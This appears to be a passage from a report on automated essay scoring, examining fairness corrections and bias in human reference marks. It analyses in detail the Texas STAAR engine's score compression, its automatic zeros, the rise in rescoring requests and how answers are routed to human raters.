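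Defenders of correction can reply that a scorer that detects a writer's background from the text already treats groups differently, and that a correction only restores the mark a human rater would have given. This argument is reasonable for corrections that give equal marks for equal work, but not for those that only match group averages. It also requires evidence that the difference is an error. Gayed says calibration could in principle remove the TOEFL offsets, but only after someone has established that they are bias. If Korean speakers' essays really are weaker within each band, raising their marks would favour them over equally good writers.

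Changing the training avoids the main objection because the finished scorer does not need to know who wrote an essay, though developers still need group labels for the training essays. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BRIDGE the Gap* on short science answers marked 0, 1 or 2. Learners with top marks wrote fewer than 1% of the answers. Other students received a larger share of top marks than learners, and a BERT scorer trained on a small sample widened that gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the content of other students' top answers in the style of learners, and added 20 of these rewrites to the training data for each question. The extra gap shrank on four of the five questions, while QWK changed by less than 0.003.

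The method assumes that content can be separated from language. This is sensible in science, where a grammatical error should not lower the mark, but an English test is partly a test of language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and have not tested the method on long essays.

### If the human marks are biased

All these comparisons treat the human mark as correct. If raters took 0.3 points off learners' essays for no good reason, a scorer that copied them perfectly would show no difference in averages or at equal human marks, while a scorer that avoided the bias would appear to favour learners. Kwako and Ormerod therefore claim only that XLNet differs from human raters, and accept that it might be fairer than the raters. They know of no public essay collection with the unbiased reference questions needed to test this.

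A second mark cannot reveal a bias that both raters share. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, used Loukina and colleagues' three measures of fairness and found no bias by gender or language on its main set of essays. It found some bias by language only among essays on which the raters agreed poorly. Random error in the human marks would make a fair scorer look biased on such essays, but real bias could also be easier to see where raters are unsure.

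A direct test would give raters some learners' essays in their original form and others with the language errors corrected, without telling them which were which. The difference in marks would show how much the errors lower them. Whether that reduction is justified would depend on the rubric, and it could be justified for TOEFL but not for a history essay.

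## Texas: computer grading of a state exam and the demand for human rescoring

Texas already uses machine marks where they have serious consequences. More than three million students take the reading papers of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) each spring, and since December 2023 a scoring engine has marked most of their written answers. The papers cover grades 3 to 8 and two high school courses, English I and English II, which students normally have to pass to graduate. STAAR results also largely determine the A–F ratings that the state gives schools and districts. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), a campus with five failing years in a row can expose its district to sanctions, including a state takeover.

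Districts have asked human raters to re-mark a fast-growing number of answers, and many of the marks have changed. These changes do not show whether the engine compresses marks. The best evidence on that is a technical report on the spring 2024 tests.

### How the state marks an answer

A recent redesign gave STAAR fewer multiple-choice questions and six to seven times as many open-ended ones, according to The Texas Tribune. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023. With the engine, it expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

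Each reading paper in spring 2024 had two short questions and an essay. When humans score an essay, two raters each give it 0 to 3 points for the development and organization of ideas ("Ideas") and 0 to 2 for language ("Conventions"). The student gets the sum of the two raters' points, so Ideas runs from 0 to 6 and Conventions from 0 to 4. If the raters differ by more than a point, an expert marks the essay and that mark counts double. An essay with 0 for Ideas also gets 0 for Conventions.

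The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a procedure much like Ohio's, in which the engine learns from human marks on field-test answers. Humans still mark all Spanish versions of the test.

The Texas Education Agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, documents the work of Cambium, the contractor that also supplies Ohio's engine. For each part of the essay score, Cambium trains one model to predict the first rater's mark and another to predict the second's. Each model produces a probability for every possible mark. The engine combines these into a probability for every possible total and awards the most probable total.

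While a given version of the engine is in use, it does not learn from one answer to the next, and state officials stress that this makes it unlike ChatGPT. But the models do change during a testing season. A few days after the spring 2024 tests closed, Cambium retrained them on answers from those tests and used the new versions to rescore everything.

The engine scores all the answers, and some then go to human raters, who don't see its mark. In spring 2024 humans marked 28.2% of 9.7 million answers, for one of three reasons:

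- Roughly one answer in ten went to humans at random, as a check on the engine.
- About 2% had unusual features, such as many words that were missing from the training answers, or marks from the two models that were far apart.
- About 16% had low confidence values. A separate model estimates how likely the engine's mark is to match a human's, and humans mark the answers in the lowest tenth. The share exceeded 10% because both the original and the retrained models could flag an answer.

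The human mark replaces the engine's in all three cases.

Other answers automatically get a 0, which no human checks, if they are blank, are refusals such as "I don't know", are written mainly in Spanish, have eight words or fewer, or copy at least 80% of their text from the test. In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays, or some 320,000, got a 0 under these rules, as did nearly 16% of essays in grade 3.

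### The zeros of December 2023

The dispute began with the first tests the engine marked. The Dallas Express reported that 8 in 10 written answers on the English II test that autumn received a 0. Menchaca (2026), in the Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, says agency officials pointed to other causes, including the many students retaking the exam. In explanatory slides, the Texas Education Agency distinguished the change in scoring from the redesign of the test. It offered districts more information on certain students' essays to help them answer questions.

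The agency's explanation is plausible. Zeros are common under this rubric even from human raters, because an essay can have a controlling idea and still earn a 0 if it lacks structure and development. In spring 2024, human raters gave 0 for Ideas to 23% of a random sample of English II essays, after the automatic zeros had been removed. With those included, about three in ten English II essays got a 0. Students who had already failed the test would probably do worse, but this comparison cannot show whether eight in ten of them would get a 0. To find out, human raters would have to mark a random sample of the December answers without seeing the engine's marks.

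Compression, at least, cannot explain the zeros, because it would produce too few of them.

### How much the engine compressed marks in 2024

The random sample allows a direct check because humans and the engine independently marked the same essays, about 288,000 after exclusions. The Texas Education Agency does not publish the average engine mark at each human mark, but the slope can be calculated from the QWK, averages and standard deviations that it does publish.

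The right comparison is a second pair of human raters, because each human score is a sum of two marks. Adding two marks cancels some of the raters' errors. If single raters' marks correlate at r, the totals from two such pairs should correlate at 2r/(1 + r), a result known as the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.78, that gives 0.88. The table applies it to the published human–human agreement for Ideas:

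| Test | Engine's slope | Second human pair's slope | Zeros: humans / engine | Sixes: humans / engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 27% / 26% | 2% / 2% |
| Grade 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 24% / 18% | 7% / 6% |
| Grade 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 47% / 38% | 5% / 4% |
| Grade 6 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 33% / 27% | 15% / 12% |
| Grade 7 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 21% / 20% | 8% / 10% |
| Grade 8 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 22% / 19% | 10% / 9% |
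| English I | 0.91 | 0.91 | 32% / 28% | 10% / 10% |
| English II | 0.89 | 0.86 | 23% / 21% | 11% / 14% |

The engine's slope and the human pair's slope both average 0.87. On most of the tests, the engine compressed Ideas marks about as much as a second pair of humans would have, or slightly less. The clear exceptions are grades 5 and 6, where it compressed them more. Overall, the engine did far better than the language models tested on ASAP 2.0 or on university essays. The estimate of the human slope may be slightly too low, because experts settled the largest disagreements, which made the final human scores more reliable.

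The way the engine combines its two models may explain why it gave fewer zeros than humans on every test. Suppose both models give an essay a 60% chance of a 0 and a 40% chance of a 1. The chance that both marks are 0 is 36% (0.6 × 0.6), and the chance of one 0 and one 1 is 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The engine awards the most likely total, which is 1, although each model alone would have given a 0. When the two models agree and the only alternative is the neighbouring mark, the total is 0 only if the chance they give to a 0 is above two-thirds. The grade 5 results fit this well, since the engine gave a total of 1 to 18% of essays and humans to only 9%. The same arithmetic should make 6s rarer at the top of the scale, but the engine gave more of them than humans did in grade 7 and English II, so something else must also affect the marks.

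Cambium judged the engine by limits like those in ETS's acceptance rules, and the engine met them on every question in the random sample. QWK for Ideas ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. The engine's Ideas marks averaged 0.04 standard deviations too high for students still learning English, compared with 0.02 for White students. Both figures are small, as expected when compression is mild.

These results come from the company that built the engine, exclude the automatic zeros, and cover only one season's questions and models. In its 2023 document, the agency said that the engine must agree with humans as often as humans agree with each other, but Cambium's limits allow exact agreement on short answers to be up to 5.25 percentage points lower. On one English II short answer, it was 4.6 points lower.

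### The rise in rescoring requests

Parents and districts can ask for a human to rescore an answer, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. Districts submitted 2,758 requests about written answers on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, twice as many as the year before. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that requests used to be rare and that superintendents had learned from each other and from news coverage that they could and should make them.

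By then, Duncan Klussmann, a former superintendent, had told Texas Public Radio (2024) that the agency needed to be very transparent about its methods. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, had warned that the engine could repeat biases in the human marks and push teachers to teach formulaic writing that suits the algorithm. It had also complained that the agency had not yet released a promised technical report. Kelly Kovacs, a district's chief academic officer, had told the San Antonio Report that it was hard to see how the engine was not artificial intelligence.

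Jake Kobersky, the agency's spokesperson, told Menchaca that marking essays by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The extra cost is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests in 2026. Kobersky also argued that the hybrid system applies human judgment "where it matters most".

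### What the rescoring figures show

About 21% of the 2026 requests led to a higher score. Ordinary disagreement between raters could produce increases that often. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human raters gave the same Ideas total to an average of 54% of essays. A second pair of humans would probably match the first pair about as often, since their estimated agreement is similar. Rescoring randomly chosen essays would then change the Ideas total for nearly half of them, and about 23% of all the essays would go up. Raters agree more often on short answers, which can also be rescored, so the expected share of increases would be lower for a mix of essays and short answers.

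Districts also chose which answers to submit. Schools notice when a student they know writes well gets a surprisingly low score, and such a score is more likely than most to be too low by chance. Re-marking would raise many of these scores whether a machine or a person had given them. The change from 2025 to 2026 suggests that districts began with the cases most likely to succeed. If the number of raised scores doubled between those years, about 31% of requests succeeded in 2025, while the additional 43,000 or so requests in 2026 brought only about 6,700 more increases, or roughly 16%.

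San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests, a much smaller figure that the agency can cite. This is not an error rate either, because no one rescored the great majority of answers.

Of the raised scores, 58% had come from the engine and 42% from humans. If humans marked 28% of the answers, as they did in 2024, an answer marked by a human was nearly twice as likely to have its score raised as one marked by the engine. This is evidence against the engine being the main problem, but it does not prove that the engine marks more accurately than people, because humans get the difficult answers. Two human raters gave the same mark 12 percentage points less often on the 2024 low-confidence essays than on the random sample, so a third reading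 would also change more of those marks. Success rates cannot be compared because the published figures do not include the number of rescoring requests that concerned human marks.

It is unclear whether a rescoring request can lower a score. The agency's 2023 document waives the fee if the score "changes" but doesn't specify a direction, and the reports of the 2026 reviews mention only increases. If scores can't fall, a district risks only the fee, and every round of requests will raise the average even if the original scores were right on average.

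None of these figures measures compression. That would require the original and new marks for essays at every level, including strong essays that nobody thought to submit for rescoring and weak essays that districts had no reason to submit because the marks were too high.

Experts could supply the missing information by re-marking a random sample of a few thousand answers without knowing who marked them first. Half the answers would have been marked by the engine and half by humans, with the two groups matched for difficulty. The results would show how often each kind of mark is too high as well as too low. Texas may not need new marking to measure the engine's errors, because humans already mark a random tenth of the answers, and those marks could be used to calculate the average error at each score level every year.

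### The rating changes of September 2026

Some school ratings rose in September 2026 after a review that was separate from the requests for rescoring. According to *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026), about 27,200 students received extra credit on the reading tests, and the ratings of nine campuses and five districts went up. The review covered "text entry" questions, where students type a number, a word or a short phrase. The agency says that the engine had not marked any of these answers. Its content experts had looked for answers that deserved credit but had been rejected by rules that were too strict, such as "ferst" for "first", and they did not lower any scores.

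The review still shows that small, one-sided changes in marking can alter a school's or district's public rating, even when only 1.7% of the exams reviewed gain any credit. Southwest, a district of nearly 15,000 students, went from 79 to 80 points, which raised its grade from a C to a B. Central Middle School in Galveston rose six points to 75, up from a D.

### Which answers humans should check

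Texas can afford to have people mark about a quarter of its exam answers, so it matters which answers they mark. Rangel and Davalos advise sending people the answers that the computer predicts will get very high or very low marks, but a study of short answers found the largest errors in the middle of the scale.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) compared markers on two biology questions from Israeli high schools, one on smoking and one on anaemia. A rubric listed ten points that a full explanation should contain, and a biology education expert recorded which of them each answer included. The test set had answers from 152 students. A second expert, a fine-tuned BERT-type network and three general language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) then marked the same answers. The study measured error as the number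 of points, out of ten, on which a marker differed from the first expert.

The second expert agreed closely with the first at every level of quality. The automated scorers did well on answers with nearly all or almost none of the points but much worse on those in between. When GPT-4o had two marked examples per point, it differed from the expert on an average of three or more of the ten points for answers that contained four to six of them. More examples helped, and the network fine-tuned on 669 students' answers did best overall. With ten examples, GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o.

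This result is compatible with compression in essay marks, partly because the two kinds of marking differ. A biology answer that makes all ten points is easy to recognise, and the experts had almost always agreed on each point in earlier marking, so there is little uncertainty to pull the best answers' marks towards the average. An essay's top mark depends on a general judgment, and even trained raters often disagree about it.

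The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted point by point or by their effect on the total score. If a model misses one point in a middling answer and wrongly credits another, the two errors cancel out in the total. In a perfect answer, every error lowers the total. Scores can therefore be compressed even when errors are most frequent in the middle, because errors at either end of the scale all move the total toward the middle.

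Both studies also group answers by the human mark, but a testing agency deciding which essays to review has only the machine's mark. If the machine's marks are compressed, the essays with the largest errors are not among those it marked highest or lowest. In the earlier worked example, essays that humans marked 6 got an average of 4.92 from the machine, so someone looking for overlooked 6s should read the essays that the machine marked 4 or 5. Checking predicted extremes instead helps catch essays that a stretched scale has wrongly pushed to the top or bottom. Rangel and Davalos's correction often made that error, so their advice suits their scorer. Middling answers deserve the most attention when a teacher wants to know which parts of a topic a student has understood.

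The low-confidence rule mostly selects essays from the middle of the engine's scale. In the 2024 random sample, the engine gave 14% of English II essays a 6 for Ideas and 21% a 0. Among the low-confidence essays, it gave only 1% a 6 and 6% a 0. Outside the random sample, humans therefore see few of the engine's extreme marks.

The rule found essays whose scores the engine had compressed. In grade 6, humans gave 41% of the low-confidence essays a 0 for Ideas and 11% one of the top two marks, while the engine gave those marks to 17% and 6%. Across the eight tests, the engine's slope on low-confidence essays was between 0.42 and 0.69, while a second pair of humans would have had a slope between 0.59 and 0.78. Replacing the engine's marks on these essays with human ones restored some of the lost spread. In grade 6, the standard deviation of Ideas marks was 2.12 for the engine on the random sample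 and 2.22 for the final marks on all essays, compared with 2.26 for human marks.

On six of the eight tests, humans gave the low-confidence essays lower average Ideas marks than the engine did, by as much as 0.43 points in grade 4. A district that expects human readers to be more generous may be judging from the rescoring requests, where the reported changes are all increases.

Texas might do better to have the engine flag an answer for human rescoring when its mark is uncertain and one point more or less would change whether the student passes. This check could run once the student's total is available. The state would still need the random sample, since a confidence model trained on the engine's past errors can miss a new kind of error.

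The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Developers will have to disclose how accurate such a system is, and the people who oversee it must be able to override its results. The Act sets no limit on compression and does not specify which answers a person should read. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027.
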